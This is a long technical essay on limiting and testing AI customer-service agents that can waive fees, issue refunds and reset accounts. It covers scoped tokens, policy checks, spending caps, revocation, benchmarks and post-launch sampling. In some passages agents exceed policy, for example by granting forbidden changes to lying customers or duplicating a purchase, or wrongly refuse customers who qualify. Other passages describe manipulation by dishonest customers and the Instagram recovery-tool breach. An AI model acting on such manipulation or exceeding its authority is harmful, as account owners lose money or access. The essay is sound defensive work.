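A customer can authorize an agent to change her email address because she can change it herself, but she can't authorize it to waive her late fee. That authority has to come from someone at the company who holds it, such as the head of billing. The token's `sub` entry, which names the customer, only confines the agent to her account. If the company overlooks this distinction, it may build an agent that can do only what customers can already do on the website, or one with all the powers of a billing administrator.

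Ibrahim and Li prove that their system allows an agent's request only if, at that moment, a person has the permission in question, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the company's systems. If any of these conditions lapses, access ends at the next check. The proof covers only requests that go through the check, so it would not apply to requests sent over a forgotten direct connection to the billing database.

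They also define several kinds of delegation, which a company can combine. The token above is scoped, because it covers one account and two actions, and temporal, because it expires. The company could also require several people to authorise a delegation together, or set the permitted depth to zero so that the agent is not allowed to pass its authority on.

The extra checks take little time. Ibrahim and Li tested them on a laptop processor with simulated permissions for shared files and chat channels, and the median check took under 7 milliseconds even with about 786,000 recorded relationships. The mean time more than doubled in the largest tests because a few checks were much slower, but a customer waiting for a chat reply would hardly notice the delay. But their framework has no general way to count, so it can't by itself enforce a rule such as one waiver in twelve months.

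### Credentials for one customer and one task

A narrow token limits the damage when the model gets something wrong. If the agent picks up another customer's account number from a note, the call fails because the number doesn't match the token. A stolen token gives access to only one account and expires after five minutes.

The permissions in a token matter even if the agent never uses them. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover the unauthorised effects an agent could still cause as well as what it did. If an agent has handled 10,000 fee waivers correctly but its credential also lets it change email addresses, a single conversation that went wrong could have led to an account takeover at any point.

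The model shouldn't receive the token. The program that executes tool calls can hold it and attach it to each request, so a customer can't get the model to reveal it. MiniScope, one of the systems in the survey, keeps reusable credentials with an intermediary in this way. The company can also bind the token to a secret key, so that a copy doesn't work without the key. But *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't protect against malicious code already running inside the agent's system.

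### A policy check on every call

A valid token gets the agent's request as far as the policy check, which examines what the agent wants to do. For `waive_fee(A-1093, $15)`, the code should confirm that:

- the account matches the one in the token
- the latest bill contains a late fee of exactly $15
- the customer has had no waiver in the past twelve months
- the waiver fits within the company's caps.

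Before `restart(line)` runs, a check outside the model should confirm that the customer has paid and that the company cut off that line because of the unpaid bill. The second condition stops the agent from restarting her son's line by mistake.

The check has to look these facts up itself. If the tool accepted a call such as `waive_fee(account, $15, earlier_waivers=0)`, the model would supply the number that limits it. Values that determine where money or access goes also need to come from a trusted source. ToolFence, another system in the survey, checks where the sensitive values in a call came from. The phone company could use this to require that a refund's card number come from its own payment records and never from the chat.

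Zhou and Zhang separate information that helps an agent decide from permission to act. A customer's explanation that she paid late because she was in the hospital is evidence the agent can consider. But if she also writes that a manager has approved a $400 refund, the approval still has to come through the manager's own login. A document she uploads cannot authorize the refund either, however official it looks.

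The model still judges whether the hospital story is true, so a customer who lies persuasively may get a $15 waiver. But the policy check stops that customer from getting a second waiver that year, a refund, or someone else's phone number.

A correct policy can also lose its limits on the way into the software. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general, so the mail service accepts it even when the agent writes to Bob. The phone company would make the same mistake if it turned "waive one late fee on this account" into a general permission to write to the billing system. They express the requirement as

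α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here *P* is the approved policy, *M(P)* is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and *E* gives the effects those controls let through. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. In words, the software must not allow anything the policy forbids.

The condition covers only calls that the policy forbids. A check that blocked every waiver would satisfy it but wrongly refuse every customer who qualified. The company therefore also has to confirm that permitted calls go through.

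Tools can have effects that their names don't reveal. `restart(line)` might add a $10 reconnection charge or begin a new contract term. Zhou and Zhang suggest writing an "effect contract" for each tool that describes everything the tool can read, send or change, so that the check can compare those effects with the policy. Someone has to update this description whenever the tool changes, or the check will approve effects that nobody considered.

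### Reserving a share of the cap

Caps on totals can fail when many customers make requests at once. Suppose the agent can grant 600 waivers a night and has already granted 590. If 50 more requests arrive together, all 50 checks may read the total before any of them adds to it. All 50 requests then pass, and the total reaches 640.

An atomic reservation prevents this. The program tests whether there is room and claims it in one step that no other request can interrupt. If *U* is the amount already used, *R* the amount on hold for requests in progress, *x* the new request and *C* the cap, the program continues only if

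*U* + *R* + *x* ≤ *C*

and immediately adds *x* to *R*. The first ten requests get a place and the other 40 go to people. When a waiver goes through, its share moves from *R* to *U*. If it definitely fails, the share becomes available again.

The count has to cover every agent that shares a cap. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and whose agent hands the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. Similarly, a phone company that keeps separate waiver counts for its chat agent and its voice agent would let a customer get a waiver from each.

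Retries cause a related problem when the connection drops and the agent doesn't know whether a waiver went through. The usual remedy is to give each operation an identifier so that the billing system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. But Zhou and Zhang warn that after a timeout an agent may change the amount, split the request or switch to another tool, so that the identifier no longer matches. If `waive_fee` times out, for example, the agent might try a $15 goodwill credit instead. The phone company can guard against this by attaching the identifier to the October late fee itself and requiring every credit to state which charge it is for.

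The reservation should stay in place until the billing system confirms what happened. Releasing it early could let the agent exceed the cap, but never releasing reservations for failed requests would gradually use up the cap. The program therefore has to query the billing system about the original request and pass the case to a person if it can't get an answer.

### A $15 waiver and a $400 refund

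The table follows two requests through these checks. The first is the late-fee waiver. In the second, a customer who paid a $400 bill twice wants one payment back, which is more than the agent may refund alone.

| Check | $15 waiver | $400 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Account login | Login and a one-time code |
| Agent's token | This account, `waive_fee`, five minutes | This account, `propose_refund`, five minutes |
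| Facts from the ledger | A $15 late fee, no waiver in twelve months | Two matching payments, no earlier refund |
| Destination | The next bill | The card that made the second payment |
| Authority | The agent alone | An adviser approves this exact refund |
| Caps | Reserve one waiver and $15 | Reserve $400 |
| Execution | Credit this fee once | Use a credential that works once, for this refund |
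| No confirmation | Keep the reservation, query billing | Keep the reservation, query the card processor |

The one-time code must go to a phone number or email address that was on the account well before the conversation began. If someone changed the email address an hour ago, entering a code sent there shows only that the same person is making the request. Proof of identity matters less when the result of an action can go only to a fixed destination, such as a refund to the owner's card, because a thief gains little from it. A replacement SIM needs the strongest proof because a thief could gain a great deal from it.

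The adviser has to approve the exact refund that the agent will carry out. Otherwise, the amount or the card could change after she approves it. The Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues describe, deals with this by computing a digest, a short code derived from the transaction's details. If the payer, payee, amount or destination changes, the digest changes too, and the approval no longer matches.

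The protocol reserves the money before it issues a credential for the payment. The credential works once, for one transaction, and the payment system uses it up as the money moves. With an ordinary session credential, an agent can gather information and propose payments but can't make them. Ten conditions must all hold at the moment of payment, including a matching digest, the required approvals and an unused credential. Routine payments need no human involvement, but a new payee, a larger sum or a payment that can't be reversed requires biometric approval from someone with separate authority.

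Five executives of ChainIT, the company that sells the system, wrote the paper, which specifies the system but doesn't evaluate it. Still, a company can adopt the most useful parts without buying the rest. For the $400 refund, these are an approval tied to exact details, a reservation and a single-use credential. The $15 waiver needs only the reservation, because the company applies it to the customer's bill and can reverse it.

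### Withdrawing the agent's authority

If the company discovers that its agent is misreading waiver histories, it has to be able to withdraw the agent's authority immediately, at any hour. Whether this stops a particular request depends on how far that request has been processed.

New calls fail at the next policy check if the check uses a current list of permissions. A system that relies on the token alone will accept it until it expires, which is one reason to keep tokens short-lived. Looking up the current status for every call prevents this but adds a delay, and requests fail if the lookup service goes down. Blackburn and colleagues would accept a recently stored status for low-risk transactions and require a live lookup for high-risk ones. On the phone account, that would mean a stored status for the $15 waiver and a live lookup for the $400 refund.

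Withdrawing a token doesn't recall a request that another system has already received. As Zhou and Zhang note, stopping that request requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out, and nobody can take back information that has reached its recipient. Delayed actions are easier to overlook. If the agent scheduled a plan change for the first of the month, the program should check the agent's authority both when the agent requests the change and when it takes effect.

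The company should be able to withdraw the agent's permission for one action without disabling the others. The fault in the waiver history is a reason to stop waivers, but not to stop restarting lines for customers who have paid. Without a separate switch for each action, the night manager has to either allow more wrong waivers or leave those customers without phone service.

### Checking the order of the steps

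A policy check on each tool call can't detect errors outside those calls, such as when the agent skips a question it should have asked, gives the customer wrong instructions, or refuses without trying. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy concern the order of steps, compared with about 4% in the retail policy and 5% in the airline policy. For instance, when a customer reports a fault, the agent must diagnose it, tell the customer what to do, and then confirm that the fix worked. Much of this process doesn't change the account.

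There is a proof that even a perfect checker can guarantee a correct procedure only if it runs before every point where the agent could first go wrong. A checker that runs only before account changes will miss any earlier mistakes.

PolicyGuide tries to cover more of these points. It turns the written policy into a flow chart in advance. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model works out where every open request stands on the chart and tells the agent the next required step. Kang and colleagues compared this with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, in which a second model checks each proposed change against a list. The figures are the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 handled correctly in all four attempts:

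| Task | No outside check | Check on each change | Check on the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, change forbidden | 75% | 100% | 92% |
| Airline, change permitted | 19% | 19% | 35% |
| Retail, change forbidden | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Retail, change permitted | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| Telecom, change forbidden | 44% | 49% | 72% |
| Telecom, change permitted | 4% | 3% | 55% |

With a check on each change, the airline agent reliably withheld what the policy forbids, but the check barely helped customers who qualified for a change. Following the whole workflow helped those customers a great deal in telecom, somewhat in airline and hardly at all in retail, where the overall gain wasn't statistically significant. In airline, it was slightly worse than the simpler check at stopping forbidden changes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the airline agent, the two systems scored the same overall.

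Kang and colleagues also put the flow chart in the agent's own prompt and removed the second model. This did not improve performance on permitted changes in any of the three areas, and in retail the score fell from 56% to 31% on a smaller set of tasks. A better description of the procedure was evidently not enough without something outside the agent to track it.

PolicyGuide isn't a hard limit either. It blocks only the first unauthorised change the agent attempts after each customer message, so an agent that ignored the warning and immediately repeated the call would succeed. The second model can also be fooled. Under PolicyGuide, airline customers who lied still got a forbidden change in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 12.5% under PolicyGuard. The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation. The phone company could reasonably use such a system to help its agent finish the job, while ordinary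 code enforces the amounts, counts and caps.

The company can also apply the policy check to refusals by making the agent submit each one as a tool call, such as `refuse_waiver(account, reason)`. The code can then look up whether the customer really had a waiver this year, or whether the refusal would leave her without a phone and so needs to go to a person. The agent might still refuse her in the chat without making the call. To catch that, the company can flag every chat in which a customer asked for something and the agent recorded neither a grant nor a refusal.

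### The breach of Instagram's recovery assistant

In December 2025, Meta was launching an AI support assistant to help people recover their accounts, according to eWEEK's *Meta Turns to AI for Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). The following March, Meta wrote that its AI support could help prevent account takeovers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. Meta also said it was rigorously testing these systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*.

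The breach began on 17 April 2026, according to the Maine Attorney General's listing. Meta's recovery tool, High Touch Support, could email a password reset link to someone who was locked out. The system should have confirmed that the email address belonged to the account before sending the link, but it didn't, so strangers received reset links for other people's accounts.

Meta switched off the tool that day and cancelled every outstanding link sent through the faulty path, according to its letter to Nebraska. It also made the owners of potentially affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again, and told them to reset their passwords. The intruders could have reached direct messages, dates of birth, contact details and linked services, but Meta said it didn't know what, if anything, they had viewed. Their targets included the Obama White House account, according to Help Net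 Security.

The count of up to 20,225 people may also leave some out. In Nebraska, Meta counted only people who had no second login step and whose accounts a stranger had probably entered. That excludes anyone whose password a stranger reset but whose second login step kept the stranger out.

this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) describes hackers tricking a chatbot, whereas Meta maintains that the tool worked and a separate code path was at fault. The distinction is useful to an engineer. If Meta is right, a better model or a stricter prompt would have left the bug in place, and the same bug behind an ordinary web form could have let strangers in too. A more suspicious model might have turned some of them away, but it would also have turned away people who had genuinely lost access to their old email address.

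The distinction between a failure in the tool and a failure in the code behind it is much less useful as a defence, because the owner of a stolen account is harmed either way. A tool that passes on whatever address it receives is safe only if the code behind it checks the address. Meta chose to connect the two, and nobody can call such a tool safe without testing them together.

The second login step did protect people, because it didn't depend on the check that failed. The phone company should want the same independence in its own systems, so that a single bug doesn't expose an account. Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

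The phone company can go further and use a tool that doesn't let the agent supply an email address. With a tool such as `send_reset_link(account)`, ordinary code takes the address from the account record, and nothing typed in the chat can change it. Because the link can go only to the address on file, most customers can have it within seconds. Those who have lost access to that address have to go through a slower, separate identity check.

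## Testing the agent before launch and checking it afterwards

An engineer can check code such as `send_reset_link(account)` by reading it, but can't tell from an agent's prompt whether its model will accept a hospital stay as a good reason for paying late. To find out, the phone company has to give the agent test cases and check what it does to the account.

### A simulated customer and a test database

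The best-known public tests of this kind are τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, which Kang and colleagues used to test PolicyGuide. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent gets a company's written policy and tools, some of which only read records while others change them. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 14 tools in the retail version of τ-bench and 12 in the airline version.

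A similar task for the phone company might give the simulated customer the facts of the late-fee case. After the conversation, a program marks the run as a pass or a fail. It compares the database with the correct state, which here means one $15 credit, one active line and no other change. Chen and colleagues explain that in τ²-bench the agent must also have told the customer any required information, but can reach the right result in any way.

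The retail set has 114 tasks and the airline set has 50. In the telecom set, which is about troubleshooting, both the agent and the simulated customer have tools.

LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists telecom scores for 30 models as of May 2026, all from the models' own developers. The average was 78.6%, and the highest was 99.3%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 also led on the retail tasks in August, with 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*. Meta tested its own Muse Glimmer on 110 retail tasks and published a score of 87.1% in October, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*. Airline scores were lower, and the leader in August was LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, from the Chinese company Meituan, with 76.5%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline*.

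A buyer should treat these scores as rough, partly because the tests have had faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the marking key. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their public leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

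The model that plays the customer also affects the score. Chen and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.5 as a retail agent and counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded in at least three of four runs. It passed 58.8% of the tasks when Gemini 2.5 played the customer and 78.1% when Gemini 3.5 did. Small differences between models also mean little on a set of 114 tasks, where a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

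### Getting the same request right every time

An agent that handles a request correctly 95% of the time will get all of eight independent repeats right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Testers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits a programmer, who can try several times and keep the best result, but not a phone customer, who can't discard a wrong refusal.

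To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If the agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 35/70, or 50%. The tester then averages the estimates across all tasks.

The 66% figure assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. If it always got the same 95% of tasks right and always failed the other 5%, its pass^8 would be 95%. Comparing the average with pass^k therefore helps show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some of them. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash three times on 555 business tasks. It averaged 85.5% success and got 78.2% of the tasks right in all three runs. If failure had been equally likely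 on every task, the second figure would have been about 63%, so many of the failures must have come from tasks that it failed repeatedly.

Consistent failures are easier for a company to deal with than unpredictable ones. If the phone company's agent always mishandles accounts with two lines, engineers can fix the lookup or send those customers to a person. If it mishandles one request in twenty for no visible reason, the company can't tell in advance which customers need help.

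The agent with the best average isn't always the most dependable. Saeidi and colleagues trained small open models in two ways. On the retail tasks, one version of a model succeeded in 27.6% of single attempts but got only 12.2% of the tasks right four times in a row (pass^4). The other version averaged slightly less, 26.1%, but its pass^4 was higher, at 16.5%. Both are far too weak for real accounts, but a company could face the same choice between two much better models.

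Rabanser and colleagues examined dependability more closely by testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks that contained no errors and GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks such as web research. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was and used a language model to check for rule breaches.

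The twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The score for consistency of results on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and these scores are averaged across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the score measures whether the results are the same, not whether they are correct. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

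Two years of new models had brought only small gains in overall reliability, though the gains were larger on the airline tasks than on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but many were still sensitive to wording. At the phone company, "please waive my late fee" and "take that $15 off" could therefore get different answers.

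Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success more closely than that of earlier models, and on the airline tasks they were generally better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. A company could pass low-confidence cases to a person, once it has confirmed that the same pattern holds for its own requests. Recent models also broke the rules less often. In every model, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund.

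### The right result by the wrong route

An agent can give a customer a correct reply after mishandling her account. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tasks, the agent completed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was correct, and it had used the required tools in the right order. Only a check of the final records caught the duplicate, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

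The three researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer-service software. Their benchmark covers nine areas of business, and an agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check that applies. Sixteen systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6%. Judging only the reply would have raised the scores of the four systems that the researchers examined in detail by 10.5 to 11 points. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56.4%. Muse Glimmer did best there, at 68%, but came twelfth overall, so a company should look for results on work like its own.

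Of the 555 tasks, 165 explicitly prohibited something, such as using a certain tool or changing a protected record. The systems respected these prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts but passed every check in only 66.8%, so in about a quarter of attempts an agent did nothing forbidden but still failed the task. A test that checked only for forbidden changes would have passed those attempts, even though some customers would not have received what they were owed.

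Conversely, a correct final record can hide a faulty procedure. If a US bank wants written confirmation of a payment error that a customer reported orally, it has to tell her so and give her the address to send it to. An agent might file her dispute correctly without telling her this. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored results and procedure separately on 120 tasks in six regulated areas, including banking and telecoms. Seven models reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but did so by the right procedure in only 13.8%. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%.

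The second figure depends heavily on the marking. Code checked matters such as the order of steps, and a language model judged the wording. Yu and colleagues compared that model's verdicts with a human expert's on 120 runs, and the two agreed on 88%. The expert agreed with 95% of the model's findings of a breach, but with only 70% of its findings of no breach. The model was therefore too lenient more often than too strict, at least on these runs, which the researchers had also used to develop it. Software engineers reviewed the marking criteria, so a failure means that the agent broke the rules as the benchmark interprets them, and a court might interpret them differently.

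An agent's score can depend heavily on which checks the test includes. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got both the result and the procedure right in 20.8% of runs when software submitted the change after the customer confirmed it, but in 0.8% when the agent submitted it directly. Removing the checks on the method of submission raised the second figure to 18.3%. A company comparing two designs for its agent should first confirm that the test holds both to the same requirements.

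A change that helps an agent with difficult requests can coincide with worse results on easy ones. When Chen and colleagues added their extra checks to a retail agent running on OpenAI's GPT 5.5, it passed 53 of the 61 tasks with conflicting demands, up from 48, but its total across all 114 tasks fell from 96 to 89. So its passes on the other 53 tasks, most of them routine, fell from 48 to 36. This drop is hard to explain, since Chen and colleagues report that only requests with conflicts went through the extra checks. Whatever the reason, the phone company should rerun its ordinary waiver requests after every improvement aimed at unusual ones.

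### Pairing honest and dishonest requests

Some customers ask for things they aren't owed, but a test made up only of such requests would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses everyone. *TACT-BENCH* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by matching every dishonest request with at least one honest request of a similar kind. The test is set in an online shop with 33 tools. The shop's written policy, which the agent can read and the simulated customer can't, explicitly forbids what the dishonest customer wants.

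In one test of how agents handle dishonest requests, an agent fails if it does something forbidden, or if it refuses correctly but then doesn't complete a permitted alternative that the customer accepts. The average failure rate across six models was 39%, ranging from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. In a harder version of the test, the average was 56%.

The researchers tried two safeguards. Ordinary code that compared each proposed change with the policy and the records cut the average failure rate to 31%, but it missed violations that showed up only in the conversation. PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' checker, which uses a second model, cut the rate to 30%. Reminding the agent of the policy did not help. In the harder version, when the researchers sent two of the models the full policy again just before the dishonest request, the failure rate was 51.3%, compared with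 50.4% without the reminder.

Pairing dishonest requests with honest ones allows a combined score. For each dishonest request, the agent scores 0 unless it explicitly refused the forbidden part and handled the rest correctly. If it did both, its score is the share of the matching honest requests that it completed. An agent that refuses every request or grants every request therefore scores 0.

| Agent | Failures, no safeguard | Failures, code | Failures, second model | Paired score, no safeguard | Paired score, code | Paired score, second model |
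|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 35% | 33% | 47% | 60% | 52% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 37% | 35% | 43% | 51% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42% | 31% | 28% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 27% | 25% | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 29% | 31% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 27% | 26% | 60% | 69% | 60% |

The second model looks slightly better than the code when only failures are counted, but it does worse on the paired score because agents with the second model completed fewer honest requests. Claude Opus 4.8's paired score was lower with the second model than with no safeguard.

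The phone company can write pairs of test cases from its own policy. For example, two simulated customers send the same message about a hospital stay, but one has never had a fee waived and the other had a waiver four months ago. The agent should waive the first customer's fee and pass the second customer's case to a person as a possible exception. If it treats both customers the same way, it has ignored their waiver history.

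### Testing with the company's own rules and customers

A model that scores 99% on public telecom tasks can troubleshoot phones in a simulation. It may never have seen a rule that allows one waiver in twelve months, and the score doesn't show which reasons it would accept for granting one. The company's own database may also be slower and messier than the one in the test.

Simulated customers also differ from real ones. They have their facts ready and usually stay until the conversation ends. A real customer may misremember the date, send half a sentence, or give up after a wrong refusal. Some customers are ill, recently bereaved, unable to read well, or under pressure from someone else in the room. The benchmarks above don't report how agents treat these customers, and an average score would hide the agent's failures with them anyway. If 2% of customers need extra help and the agent fails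 all of them, its average score drops by only two points.

The company should write its own tests, starting with perhaps 200 real requests from the past year with the personal details changed. Two experienced advisers separately decide the right outcome for each. If they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and the company should clarify it before counting the result as the agent's error. Running each request eight times, for a total of 1,600 conversations, helps separate requests the agent always gets wrong from those it gets wrong occasionally.

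The test set should include difficult cases as well as typical ones. Some should involve customers who change their minds at the last moment, because the standard agent in one of Chen and colleagues' set-ups passed only 4 of 10 such retail tasks, compared with 9 of 11 where it had to look up missing details. Others should come from faults in the company's own systems, such as a payment that takes hours to appear or a connection that drops just after a waiver goes through. Each test has to check the ledger, the message to the customer and whether the agent followed the required steps, since it can get one of these wrong and the others right.

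Simulations can't replace trials with people. The company can pay volunteers, including people who speak little English or find websites difficult, to use the agent with invented accounts. It can then let the agent propose a decision on live requests while an adviser makes the real one without seeing the proposal. Comparing the two decisions reveals disagreements at no risk to the customer, but it doesn't test how the agent talks to customers, because the adviser asks the questions.

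Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company set minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent to reach before it moves from a trial to real use. They would set higher minimums for an agent that acts alone than for one whose work a person reviews. The phone company should fix these minimums before it sees the results, with separate ones for avoiding wrong grants and avoiding wrong refusals. Otherwise a manager with a launch date to meet may accept whatever score the agent got.

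### Sampling grants and refusals after launch

Good test results can go out of date. The supplier may update the model, the company may change its policy, and customers learn which explanations work on the agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because reliability can decline unnoticed. But the old tests won't show how the agent handles requests that nobody thought to include, so the company also has to review what the agent does with real customers.

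The basic method is to draw cases at random and have a person decide each one afresh. If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 cases, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher. For error-free samples of other sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, or about 3% for 100 cases.

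The upper bound on the error rate rises with each error found. At the same confidence, it is about 1.6% for one error in 300 and about 2.6% for three. Using these bounds is safer than using the observed rate when the company updates the error rate in its refund-limit calculation.

The company should sample each type of action separately. A mixed sample of 300 might include 280 fee waivers and five changes of email address. Even if all five email changes were correct, the error rate for that action could still be as high as 45%. If an action is rare, such as replacing a SIM, a person can review every case.

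The company also needs a separate sample of refusals. In the earlier example of 10,000 waiver requests, the agent granted 5,960 and refused 4,040, and 120 of those refusals were wrong. That is about 3% of refusals, so a random sample of 300 would contain about nine wrong ones. A random sample of 300 grants would contain about four. At $5 of staff time per case, both samples together cost $3,000. The refusal sample should also include chats the company flagged because the agent recorded no outcome.

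Reviewers also make mistakes. If they see the agent's decision first, they may agree with it by default, so the review screen should hide it until they have made their own. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of correct decisions would report about six errors in 300 even if the agent had made none, so a second reviewer should settle disagreements between the first reviewer and the agent. Missed errors matter more for the 1% figure, because if reviewers catch only half of the agent's mistakes, a sample of 300 with no reported errors puts the true error rate below 2% instead.

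A language model can read every conversation, which would be impractical for human reviewers. But the company shouldn't use it to calculate the official error rate, because Yu and colleagues found that an expert disagreed with their model's verdict on almost a third of the runs it had passed. The model is more useful for finding suspicious cases, and complaints and challenges also help with this. The company should keep all these cases separate from the random sample, because including cases picked for looking wrong would inflate the error rate.

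Checking random samples is a slow way to detect a sudden change. If reviewers check 20 waivers a day and the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, they have a 36% chance of finding no errors on the first day. Counting the waivers granted each night is faster. Suppose the agent gets about 100 waiver requests a night and normally grants 60. Chance alone would rarely take that number below 45 or above 75, so a night outside this range is worth investigating the next morning. There may be an innocent reason, such as an outage that made many more customers eligible.

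### When to widen, narrow or stop the agent's authority

The company should decide in advance what evidence will change the agent's limits. Otherwise, it will tend to widen them after a good month and argue about each bad one. The thresholds below are invented and assume the company accepts an error rate of about 2% for the action in question.

| What the company finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| At most three errors in 300 random grants and at most three in 300 random refusals over three months, none of them serious | Widens the limit for that action by one step, for example from $250 to $350 for refunds |
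| Twelve or more errors in 300 grants | Has a person approve each grant until it has found and fixed the cause |
| Twelve or more errors in 300 refusals | Sends every request that the agent would refuse to a person |
| A new model, prompt, policy or tool | Repeats the tests, then restarts with low caps |
| One change to the wrong customer's account, or one call that the policy check should have blocked | Stops that action immediately |

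At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 300 contains six errors on average, and twelve or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A single case of the kind in the last row shows that a safeguard outside the model has failed, so the company doesn't need statistics for that row.

The agent handles refunds of up to $250 alone and proposes larger ones for an adviser to approve. A sample of the refunds it handles alone therefore contains no requests for $350, but its proposals provide some evidence of how it would handle them. For a few months before raising the limit, the company can have advisers decide some of the larger requests without seeing the agent's proposal, then count how often the adviser and the agent agree.

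The company also should not keep sampling until it gets a result it likes. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of showing no errors in a sample of 300. If the company draws a new sample every month and acts on the first one without errors, the chance of getting such a sample within a year is about 45%. The company can prevent this by fixing the dates and sizes of the samples beforehand and counting every sample.

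For some actions, no practical sample is large enough to justify letting the agent act alone. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable for $15 waivers, but for replacement SIMs it could mean that one customer in a hundred loses her number to a thief. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 cases without an error. It should keep the separate identity check and human approval for these actions, even if the agent has performed well so far.

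Narrowing an agent's limits should be much easier than widening them. Software can lower a cap or switch off an action as soon as a count goes out of range, and any manager on duty should be able to do the same. Only the person responsible for the action should be able to widen its limit, after looking at the samples.

Stopping the agent leaves customers waiting, so the company needs a plan for them. If it stops the agent from waiving fees at midnight, with two advisers on duty, they may not get through 100 requests before morning. The agent can at least tell customers who are still waiting that a person will decide about the $15 fee the next day.

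## Choosing between immediate action, a waiting period and human approval

If the phone company's agent leaves 100 requests for the morning, the delay has a cost of its own. A customer whose line works loses little by waiting until nine o'clock for a $15 credit, but one whose line is off spends the night without a phone. The company therefore has to choose when each account action takes effect as well as who decides on it. It can:

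- act at once, and reverse the change if it turns out to be wrong
- act provisionally, with a date by which someone confirms or withdraws the change
- announce the change, wait, and go ahead unless someone objects
- have a person decide before anything changes.

| Timing | Cost to the customer | Cost to the company | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | None if the change is right; otherwise the harm until someone notices | Wrong grants that it can't recover | Those that someone notices while the company can still undo them |
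| Act provisionally | She may lose the benefit after she has come to rely on it | An investigation, and credits that people have already spent | Those that the investigation finds by the deadline |
| Announce, wait, act | The delay | Sending notices and handling replies | Those the account holder can recognise, such as a request she never made |
| A person decides first | Time in a queue | About $5 of staff time per case | Those that someone who knows the policy can see in the file |

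A waiting period and human approval catch different errors, so the slower option isn't always safer. If a payment takes three hours to reach the billing system, an adviser sees the same false debt as the agent, but a three-hour wait lets the payment appear. If a thief asks for a replacement SIM, the request may look ordinary to an adviser, but a text message during the waiting period goes to the owner, who knows she didn't ask for it. But notices rarely catch mistakes in the customer's favour, because few customers object to a $400 refund they weren't owed. An adviser who knows the policy is much more likely to stop that refund.

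### Why restarts and closures need opposite timings

A delay keeps the account as it is. If an agent waits before restarting a customer's phone service, she has no service in the meantime, so the delay works as a temporary refusal. She keeps her service during a delay before closure, while she or someone else has a chance to object.

The company can compare the two effects with a rough calculation. Let *p* be the share of requests that are wrong, *s* the share of those that a notice would stop, *H* the harm from each wrong request that goes through, and *D* the cost of the delay to a customer whose request is right. Waiting is worthwhile when

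*psH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

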